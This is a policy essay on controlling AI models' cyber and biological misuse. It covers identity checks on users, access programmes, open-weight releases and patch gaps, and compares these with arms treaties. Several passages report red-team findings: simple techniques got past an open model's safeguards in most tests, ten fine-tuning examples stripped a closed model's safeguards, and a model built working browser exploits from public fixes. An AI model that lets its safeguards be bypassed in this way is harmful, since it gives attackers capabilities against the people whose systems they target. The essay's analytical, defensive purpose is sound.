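Whether checking flagged users is worthwhile depends on *h*, the damage a malicious user does, measured as a multiple of what the average legitimate user gains from the service. The provider could instead admit or refuse all flagged users.

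- Compared with admitting everyone, the check keeps out 89 malicious users and loses 500 legitimate ones. It does better if *h* is above 500 ÷ 89, or about 5.6.
- Compared with refusing everyone, the check lets in 9,499 legitimate users along with about 10 malicious ones. It does better if *h* is below 9,499 ÷ 9.9, or about 960.

The check is therefore the best of the three options over a very wide range of *h*. Without it, the provider would have to admit everyone when *h* was below 101 and refuse everyone when it was above.

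The upper limit matters for Wybitul's argument that safety needn't suffer if a provider offers verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, since it can make the check strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. In this example, though, the check gives 10 of the 99 malicious users what they want, whereas refusing everyone gives it to none. Serving 9,499 defenders may justify helping those 10 if they want a better browser exploit, but not if they want a pandemic virus, in which case the provider should refuse even people with excellent credentials.

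The weakest assumption is that only 10 per cent of malicious users pass the check. The provider can measure how many legitimate users it turns away, because they complain, but malicious users who pass don't identify themselves. Their pass rate also depends on how hard they try. If they prepared well enough for 60 per cent to pass, the check would be the best choice only when *h* was between about 13 and 160. If they passed as often as legitimate users, it would not be the best choice at any value of *h*, because the provider would be paying for a check that didn't separate the two groups.

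The attackers who pass are also probably more capable than average, because an intelligence service can supply a passport when asked, while a bored teenager will probably give up. If the 10 who get through would have caused most of the damage, turning away the other 89 prevents much less harm than the table suggests.

### How attackers could pass

The obvious way to get past know-your-customer checks is to use a stolen identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. The operative used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed a background check and four video interviews. A company that verifies customers in two days can't easily screen them better than KnowBe4 screened this applicant.

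An attacker can also avoid the check by stealing the account of somebody who has passed it. Anthropic's security requirements are a sensible response. Members currently have to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Wybitul expects the identity check itself only to leave a trail for investigators and deter some people, which is probably right.

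An insider can pass identity checks under their real name. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial, and the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins would have passed any system that relies on a respected institution to vouch for its staff.

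Feldman and colleagues would answer that their other two tiers are meant to address this. Monitoring can catch an insider whose requests don't fit the declared project. It is much less likely to catch a vaccine researcher who misuses the influenza work that the project is supposed to involve, or a penetration tester who keeps a few of the flaws they find. Limiting the number of approved users helps a little, because an organisation with 25 has a fair chance of knowing what each of them is doing.

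Many offenders also have no record before their first offence, so sanctions lists and registries of banned users can't include them, and a background check will correctly find no wrongdoing. KYC can still deter some of them, because it attaches their name to every request. That should be enough to stop somebody with a career to lose, but it won't stop an attacker who expects to die or whose government will protect them.

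A front company takes more effort but can solve several of these problems at once. Under Anthropic's rules, a small testing firm without an accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or contract. A criminal in a hurry won't have these, but a patient intelligence service could have them in about a year. It might even run a real business whose employees don't know what it is for. The Russian operators whom OpenAI caught had set up something similar in Latin America.

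Under another October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether somebody might divert the model's abilities or force a customer to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. Such judgements must often rest on limited evidence, as with the company that imported chlorine into Sudan.

These weaknesses suggest that KYC works fairly well against amateurs but poorly against governments. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about controls on model use in general, finding that most are ready only for users of low to medium capability. Stopping amateurs is still very useful. The careless attacker who went after South Korean banks might well have failed an identity check, or given up, if the companies supplying the models had required one.

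### Privacy

An AI company that verifies its users and keeps their requests may know more sensitive things about them than a bank, which knows what its customers buy. The requests may reveal what users are afraid of, what they are working on and which of their employer's computers are insecure. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and wants providers to use tools that analyse logs without exposing individual conversations.

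Know-your-customer records are especially sensitive when the customers do security work. A spy who obtained an access programme's logs could learn which defenders are examining which systems and what unpatched flaws they have found. That information would be more valuable to the spy than most of the systems themselves. A provider that keeps these records to prevent attacks has to protect them at least as well as it protects the model.

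Customers that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can join the Cyber Verification Program without having their data kept, as long as they use the access internally. Anthropic is also building a system that will let eligible organisations store the data on cloud infrastructure they control. Both options favour big customers. An independent researcher who wants access has to hand over an ID and let Anthropic keep the requests.

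### Who gets turned away

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, so the 500 legitimate users rejected in the example would not be a random sample. Several of their interviewees wanted more flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to decide instead of an automated check.

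The companies' programmes have the same bias to varying degrees. OpenAI's life-science applicants must go through their account representative, and Fairwind's go through a Google Cloud account team. Anthropic accepts individuals, but only for Defense Access, so somebody who develops exploits alone can't get the tier meant for that work. A testing firm that opened six months ago fails the registration rule unless it has another form of proof. Anthropic also considers a country's legal environment, so some applicants may lose out because of where they are.

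This can weaken security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Where defenders protect widely used software, the harm may be small, because someone else with access can find the flaw and everyone gets the patch. But if a clinic has its own appointment system, nobody else is looking for its flaws, except possibly an attacker.

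Access has widened over time. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced plans to expand the company's programme and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. By October, individuals on a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. Six months earlier, about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, soon enough to help a defender who was only missing a document.

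### Who decides?

RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, raises a broader objection in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published during the June dispute over Fable 5. The paper accepts that there are good reasons to give different people different levels of access, but criticises companies and the US government for deciding who gets what without shared rules. It expects this to lead to what it calls fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

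Each company defines its own access tiers. Security researchers told to use "trusted access" may not know exactly what it gives them, and those denied it may have no way to challenge the decision. Anthropic's October rules partly address this by stating what evidence applicants should provide and how long a decision should take. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and approval by one company doesn't carry over to another.

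RUSI uses "exclusion" mainly to mean shutting out countries other than the United States. It argues that cutting off allied users, as happened in June, pushes governments to build their own models or rely on Chinese ones that anyone can download. If RUSI is right, a strict access programme could drive legitimate defenders towards models with no such programme, and the provider could no longer monitor their use.

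Capture is the danger that governments will shape what a company offers by putting pressure on it alone. A company that wants government contracts, or has just had a model shut down, is in a weak position to refuse. RUSI thinks a common standard would give companies grounds to refuse. The approved customer lists of June and the top tier of Anthropic's new programme support the concern about capture. A European firm that tests power grids now needs a review involving the US government before it can use the least restricted version of the model. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

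RUSI proposes agreeing on minimum disclosure and published criteria first, and leaving formal standards for later. Access should be no broader than the work requires, and it should expire. The organisers of a front company could use published criteria to learn which certificates to collect, but a determined organisation could probably work most of that out by applying and being refused. Without a published list, a small defender may never apply.

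## What can be controlled once a capable model can be downloaded?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software and write working exploits for them. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, and since then anyone has been able to run the model without identifying themselves to the company or explaining why they want to use it.

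### After the download

Know-your-customer rules depend on users having an account with a provider. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account, and their requests never leave their own computer, so the provider cannot monitor the requests or close an account. End-use controls that rely on access fail for the same reason. A licence can forbid attacks on other people's systems, as the notice on ARTEX did, but it does not stop someone from carrying them out.

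A developer could check people before letting them download a model, as Carter and Butchello propose for the riskier biological tools. This works only until one recipient posts a copy publicly, after which anyone can get the model without being checked.

Large models are hard to run, which leaves some room for control. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can identify customers and keep logs. Running a model without such a company may take a server with eight good chips, but the hardware needed for a given ability keeps shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best AI within a year or less. Checks at hosting companies will therefore mostly catch attackers who are unwilling to wait until they can run a comparable model on their own hardware.

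A downloaded model doesn't come with all of its developer's safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The training stays in the weights, but it seems weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, would help users develop exploits.

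### The decision to release

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but it can later publish weights that it wrongly withheld. This is a good reason to test the model first and to wait when the results are unclear.

Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time to update a browser, but not much else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model in training for finding flaws. The company had not intended or expected the model to get better at building exploits as well, but it more than doubled the previous version's score on ExploitBench, which tests that skill.

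Few rules govern this decision. The abandoned US export-control entry for model weights exempted published weights. The White House's voluntary reviews have not covered open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The European Union imposes safety duties on the largest models, whether or not their weights are published. But Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that many models people can run at home may fall below the computing threshold for the strictest of those duties.

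### How long does withholding a model buy?

When the developers of the strongest models keep the weights private, attackers who want an unmonitored copy must wait for someone else to publish a comparable model. Researchers have measured that wait in several ways.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two kinds of test. In one, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. In the other, models had to attack simulated networks by themselves. Attacking the main network required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

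AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figures show the gap narrowing. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model AISI matched it with on the short tasks.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and, more recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) give figures for general ability.

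| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber abilities | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Best at each time | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

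The general figures are mostly shorter, so applying the 93 days to hacking would probably understate the delay. The measured delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen.

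These lags may also be a poor guide to sudden jumps in capability such as Mythos Preview. AISI warned in July that its result couldn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived", less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

That may be slightly early. If Epoch AI's lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in a test by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

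Withholding Mythos Preview therefore seems to have caused a delay of at least four months, and perhaps seven or more if GLM-5.3 isn't quite as capable. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers learn from closed models' answers, because restricting access to a closed model would then slow those developers too.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain of steps. Someone gets the abilities they need, partly from an AI model, and misuses them. The misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A government or company can intervene at each step, and publishing the model's weights removes only some of those opportunities.

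| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the AI's help | Customer checks, refusals, withdrawal of the model | Very little after release |
| Getting whatever else the attack needs | Controls on materials, equipment and accounts | The same |
| Causing harm | Patches, spam filters, medical treatment | The same |
| Facing the consequences | Prosecution and lawsuits, with the provider's logs as evidence | Prosecution and lawsuits, without those logs |

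Anderljung and Hazell also count measures that make a later step easier. For example, a provider can record a model's outputs so that investigators with a warrant can trace one to its source. Recording outputs hardly affects ordinary users. A developer who publishes the weights also gives up this ability.

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff can also differ between restricting a model's weights and restricting all access to the model. Keeping the weights private can hurt attackers more than defenders, because most defenders can work with a hosted version, while attackers lose a copy that nobody monitors.

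Suppose, using invented figures, that withholding the weights prevents 50 per cent of the harm from misuse but also removes 10 per cent of the benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is then 50 ÷ 10, or 5, and the restriction is worthwhile if the harm from misuse is more than a fifth of the benefit from legitimate use.

If a foreign company publishes a comparable model, attackers switch to it, and the restriction prevents only 2 per cent of the harm. Some legitimate users switch too, but hospitals and government offices may refuse to run that company's model, so legitimate users still lose 8 per cent of the value. The Targetedness Ratio falls to 0.25, so the restriction is worthwhile only if misuse does more than four times as much harm as legitimate use does good. Much of the argument over open weights is about which of these two cases is more realistic.

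### Criminal law and liability

Breaking into someone's computer is a crime regardless of which model the attacker used. Anderljung and Hazell mention penalties of up to ten years in prison in the United States, and note that the law often punishes attempts too. Criminal law doesn't hinder defenders, because it applies to what people do with a flaw, not how they found it. But prosecutors need a defendant, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker in South Korea.

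Civil liability can work even if the attacker is never found, because a victim can sue a company that made the harm easier. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards. Customers can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so financial institutions bear most of the cost of fraud and have a reason to prevent it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does something similar for software. Gomes explains that it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and that it treats commercially supplied software as a product. A company could be liable if it sells a service built on an open-weight model, or if it substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026,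 so courts have yet to show how it works for AI.

Liability may not help much with unmodified misuse. A model that finds flaws for an attacker is working as advertised, and a cylinder of chlorine isn't defective because somebody dropped it from a helicopter. A victim would probably have to argue that the missing safeguards were the defect, then show that they caused the harm, which is difficult if the attacker could have used another model. Gomes accepts that liability does nothing about non-commercial misuse.

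Liability could be more useful against the makers of the software under attack. The directive also covers their products, and they are the ones who can repair the flaw.

### In biology, somebody still has to make the DNA

Open-weight models already answer questions about dangerous biology more readily than the best closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, which fits SecureBio's results. But a model can't make a virus. Building one from a genetic sequence usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies.

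DNA synthesis companies can compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins and, if it matches, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening applies whether the customer got the idea from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It burdens few legitimate customers, because few biologists order parts of a pandemic virus.

The screening has had serious gaps. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but other companies don't have to. In a test described in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped the DNA. The researchers ordered in the name of an organisation that doesn't do laboratory experiments,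 so even a basic customer check should have raised questions.

AI also makes the sequence check harder. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used open-source protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After developers updated the programs, they caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work, though an attacker may need only one of the remaining 3 per cent.

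Checking customers is a useful second line of defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screened both orders and customers. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed mandatory customer verification for federally funded institutions, with proper enforcement, and a way for providers to share information about suspicious customers. Sharing this information matters because an attacker can order one harmless-looking fragment from each of several companies.

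These controls wouldn't stop a government with its own laboratories, or an insider who already has a sample. Some laboratories also own machines that print short pieces of DNA, so the makers of those machines would have to build in the checks. Still, this attacker needs several things, and publishing the AI's weights supplies only one of them.

### In software, the remaining defence is repair

An attacker with a working exploit needs only a computer, a connection and a target that still has the flaw. Defenders therefore have to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them, and a head start helps only if they finish in time.

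Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai claims its own models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed, and in April nearly all of the first flaws Mythos Preview found were still unfixed.

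The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that they know of 10,000 flaws when the head start begins and can fix 1,500 a month. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after four months, 4,000 flaws remain. If it arrives after seven, the defenders have just finished. They could also finish within four months by fixing 2,500 a month, so hiring more people to write and test patches can do as much good as extending the head start by three months.

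Firefox's engineers had a restricted model to help them and are about as well placed as any defender. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how better models and better ways of directing them changed the work of securing the browser within a few months. Even so, an open-weight model has found a weakness in how Firefox delivers its fixes.

Firefox is open-source, so a fix can appear in the public code before the update reaches users. Anyone who reads the fix can try to work out what it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits for all six, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user visited a malicious website.

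Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix. Shipping the update sooner after the code becomes public would help more, but would leave less time for testing.

Elsewhere, repair seems to be falling behind. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities was rising exponentially. Some of this is good news, since a disclosed flaw is usually being fixed, and Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working. But we would also expect strain if models were finding flaws faster than people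 could fix them.

### Does restricting open weights make anyone safer?

People who want to restrict highly capable open-weight models point out that a release can't be undone. AISI doesn't oppose open weights in general, but it warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, and it treats the period before open models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Delay especially helps organisations that are slow to adapt. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

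Supporters of open release think the same models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools without needing a closed company's approval. Lower prices help these teams, but they help attackers too. AISI estimated that a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

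Gomes argues that restriction can defeat its own purpose. If a government closes off open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people who need AI turn to informal copies or to foreign providers outside Western rules, and regulators see less than before. Countries without advanced chips have the most to lose, because they can't train their own models and would depend on a few foreign companies. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s.

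The evidence for displacement is suggestive, but most of it is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on chips. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. That survey is about office workers, and many of the tools they use are hosted services whose providers can still keep logs. Neither example shows that restricting weights leads to more attacks. Gomes concedes that limiting access can reduce real risks where a model's abilities are extreme, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain.

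Gomes also points out that users can remove a closed model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a fair criticism of fine-tuning services, but a host can inspect the examples or stop offering fine-tuning, and it can't do either with a downloaded copy. Many attackers also don't need to fine-tune anything.

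Gomes proposes shifting control to the chips, which could keep tamper-proof records of what they compute and limit uncertified work. This might eventually work for large training runs, but it is much less promising for misuse of a finished model, which takes comparatively little computing. Gomes also acknowledges that existing chips would keep running for years without the new controls.

Lambert tried to settle part of the dispute by looking at what happened after GLM-5.3's weights were released. In early October, over a month after the release, he wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. By the end of the month he still mostly held this view, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

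His observation is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about the danger in April, because defenders had had months with Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit were fixed before its release, and how many real attacks since then used flaws that attackers couldn't have found without it.

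The two sides also disagree about who switches to another model when one is withheld. If attackers mostly wait for the next open model and defenders mostly use a hosted one, restriction does what its supporters hope. If attackers immediately switch to something just as good, and small defenders are left without a tool they can afford or are allowed to use, Gomes is right. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so an American rule against publishing weights would do little to keep attackers from getting one. Any delay now depends on how long Chinese developers take to catch up and on what they choose to publish and when, as with Z.ai's choice to wait two weeks.

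## How do the three kinds of control compare, and can they be combined?

Combining lists, end-use controls and know-your-customer (KYC) rules helps only if one control stops attackers whom another misses. The three fail against different people, but some attackers can get past all of them in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines similar controls.

### Five cases

Suppose five people want to use a general-purpose model to find flaws in software. The first works for a foreign government's front company. The second is a lone attacker with no criminal record. The third works for a vetted security firm and plans to sell some of the flaws the firm finds. The fourth is a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. The fifth is an engineer at a clinic in Kenya who wants to check the clinic's appointment system.

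The entries in the table are judgements based on how each control has performed separately, not the results of a test.

| Case | List | End-use control | KYC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government behind a front company | Useful if officials review the sale and know about the front | Weak, because the front declares a plausible use | Slow it down, but a patient front passes |
| Lone attacker with no record | Works only if it covers access, and then it blocks everyone | Weak unless the requests reveal the purpose | Fairly good for the most dangerous abilities |
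| Vetted insider | Little use, because the employer already has permission | Weak when the misuse resembles the job | Weak at the door, better for tracing afterwards |
| Criminal with a downloaded model | Useful only before release | Allows punishment, not prevention | No hold on the model, some on the proceeds |
| Defender abroad | Delays or blocks the work | Good | Good for established organisations, poor for small ones |

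A background check will find nothing on a lone attacker with a clean record, but KYC can still keep them out of the stricter access programmes. These require evidence in an applicant's favour, such as an accreditation or credit for finding a flaw, which the attacker lacks. The drawback is that a talented beginner lacks it too. An attacker who needs only the lowest tier may still get in, because it is open to individuals with ID and a believable description of their work.

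A list can help against the front company even though it describes the technology and not the buyer, because it forces the seller to apply for a licence, and the officials who read the application may have intelligence that no company has. If they have never heard of the front, they have only the cover story that the seller believed. This kind of review is practical for occasional large transfers, such as a copy of the weights, but not for every request to a hosted model.

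KYC rules can still affect the criminal with the downloaded model, but through banks rather than AI companies. Somebody who steals data or demands a ransom usually wants money, and banks have to check their customers. This defence is weak, because the authorities recover so little laundered money.

The engineer in Kenya does best under an end-use control, because she can tell the truth. But the front company can make the same statement. If the supplier becomes more suspicious of such statements, it will turn away more people like her, unless it has another source of information.

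### Who pays for mistakes, and how quickly can the rules change?

The three controls need different information, so errors in that information harm different people. A list that is too broad burdens everyone who uses the listed item. Under an end-use control, a supplier that ignores warning signs risks punishment, so it has a reason to refuse doubtful customers. If a customer deceives the supplier convincingly, the harm falls on the victims of the attack instead. Mistakes under KYC rules mostly harm rejected applicants, who disproportionately come from small or new organisations, and the people whose systems those applicants would have protected.

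Lists are usually the slowest to change. Updates to international lists can also be blocked, because every member may have to agree. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia used its position in the Wassenaar Arrangement to impede updates after it invaded Ukraine. Other countries then had to coordinate controls outside the arrangement. They couldn't expel Russia either, since the arrangement has no formal way to expel a member and takes all its decisions by consensus.

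An end-use rule seldom needs new wording when a new model appears, and an is-informed letter can apply it to one company within hours. A company can change its own KYC rules just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, replaced one access tier with three in October 2026. Changing rules quickly helps when attackers find a way round a check, but a defender who spends months collecting certificates may find that the requirements have changed.

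### What does another control add?

Suppose, with invented figures, that each control stops half the attackers and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the defenders. If the three make their mistakes independently, they let through:

- attackers: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent
- defenders: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86 per cent

Together the three controls stop 87.5 per cent of attackers, but each one adds less than the one before. The first stops 50 per cent of attackers and also stops 5 per cent of defenders, a ratio of 10 to 1. The third stops only another 12.5 per cent of attackers and also stops about 4.5 per cent of defenders, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. Whether the third is worth adding depends on how much damage the remaining attackers could do.

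It is also optimistic to assume that the three controls work independently. A front company with a real office, qualified staff and a sensible project can use the same documents for a licence application, an end-use statement and an identity check. If every attacker who passes one control passes all three, the second and third stop no additional attackers but still turn away another 9 per cent of defenders.

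A supplier learns more about a customer from different kinds of evidence than from several requests for the same paperwork. Government intelligence about the customer's owners, proof that the customer controls the system it wants to test, and a record of what it does with the model could each expose a different lie. None of these helps against a criminal with a downloaded model. In that case, the useful additions are patches and policing.

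### What would the Convention's layers be for AI?

Each layer of the Convention makes up for something another lacks. The ban by purpose covers chlorine, which the lists omit. The lists give inspectors a manageable number of plants to visit, and states do much of the enforcement through national law.

A general purpose criterion for AI could forbid using a model's ability to attack software except for permitted purposes, such as authorised testing, repair and research. Criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, so this part would add little. The Convention's second condition, that types and quantities must fit the purpose, would add more. The engineer in Kenya might ask for one demonstration exploit for each flaw in her clinic's system, which fits her explanation. If her account then requests exploits for 400 other clinics, the work no longer fits, and the provider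 can act without guessing her intentions.

This test is weaker for public software. One exploit for Firefox could affect a huge number of people, but a researcher may need to write one to report the flaw properly. The researcher, like the waterworks with enough chlorine for an attack, has a good reason to hold something dangerous.

Companies would have to make the declarations, because requiring them from every user would be impractical. Developers could declare their most capable models, the abilities found in testing, and who holds copies of the weights. Hosting companies could declare how many customers they give reduced safeguards and how they vetted those customers. Inspectors could then test the safeguards, examine the security around the weights, and review a sample of decisions to grant or refuse access. They wouldn't need to read most customers' requests, which would make the inspections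 much less intrusive.

National law would require the customer checks, define the criminal offences and oblige companies to keep logs for a set period. Logs are needed for attribution, the least developed part of this scheme. No single AI company's logs would have shown the whole South Korean operation.

A public investigation team could combine those records, much as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) combined witness statements, samples and engineering analysis in Syria. The team would need cooperation from American and Chinese companies, and their governments might refuse. It would also have to work faster than the OPCW, which attributed the Kafr Zeita attack more than nine years after it happened, because AI providers may delete their logs after a few months.

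### What do older treaties suggest?

Wasil and colleagues looked at five arrangements for dual-use technology: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that robust verification is essential. Their clearest example of what happens without it is Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no formal inspections and relied on governments to report on themselves.

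The cases also suggest that inspectors need tips from outside. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations. In Syria, doctors and rescue workers supplied much of the early evidence. An AI agreement would probably also depend on tips from victims, security researchers and company employees, so protecting whistleblowers might help as much as giving inspectors more powers.

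Inspection is hardest when illegal work can hide inside legal work, as it can when someone misuses an unmodified AI model. The United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Wasil and colleagues say it was concerned about companies' secrets and doubted that the measures would work. The American ambassador objected that a country could still conceal significant efforts in legitimate facilities that it had no duty to declare.

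Investigators who establish a violation may still be unable to do much about it. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, almost two years after the last reported chlorine attack. Russia had protected Syria with vetoes at the UN Security Council, on which both the OPCW and the IAEA rely for serious enforcement. An AI agreement that sent violations to the same council would let the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, veto action against themselves.

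Treaties can also offer countries something in return for joining. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI agreements could share safe and beneficial applications. One version would give security teams in member countries access to restricted models once their governments had set up agreed checks. The engineer in Kenya could then get access whether or not an American company had heard of her clinic, and her government would have a reason to enforce the rules.

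*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, finds that AI tools could help the organisation anticipate toxic chemicals that the Schedules don't list. The same tools could help someone design such chemicals with less time and expertise.

The working group is also concerned that, as automated laboratories spread, people may be able to run chemical work remotely and with less hands-on skill, which could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme. The group recommends that the OPCW follow these developments closely and calls for indicators of AI misuse that the organisation could share with governments. It also thinks AI could help process countries' declarations and spot inconsistencies, with people making the final judgement.

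That could improve inspections considerably, but it would do little about chlorine, because most countries make no declaration about it that inspectors could check. Shared indicators look more promising. A list of suspicious patterns doesn't have to define what a weapon is, so the OPCW could revise it without amending a treaty. The working group thinks AI is changing too fast for any single assessment to be enough.

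### Is AI too general for arms control?

Arms control has worked best on objects that inspectors can find and count, such as warheads, or on substances that hardly anyone needs, such as sarin. Inspectors cannot find and count general-purpose models, and almost every industry has a use for them. Their harmful uses range from forged articles to help with a virus. Governments could give up nerve agents without harming their economies, but no major power is likely to give up a technology it uses to write software and defend its networks. On this view, a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would miss most of the danger unless it covered most of modern computing.

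Chlorine has many uses too, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still covers it because the ban depends on purpose. AI's generality is therefore a good argument against relying on lists, but a much weaker one against a ban based on purpose.

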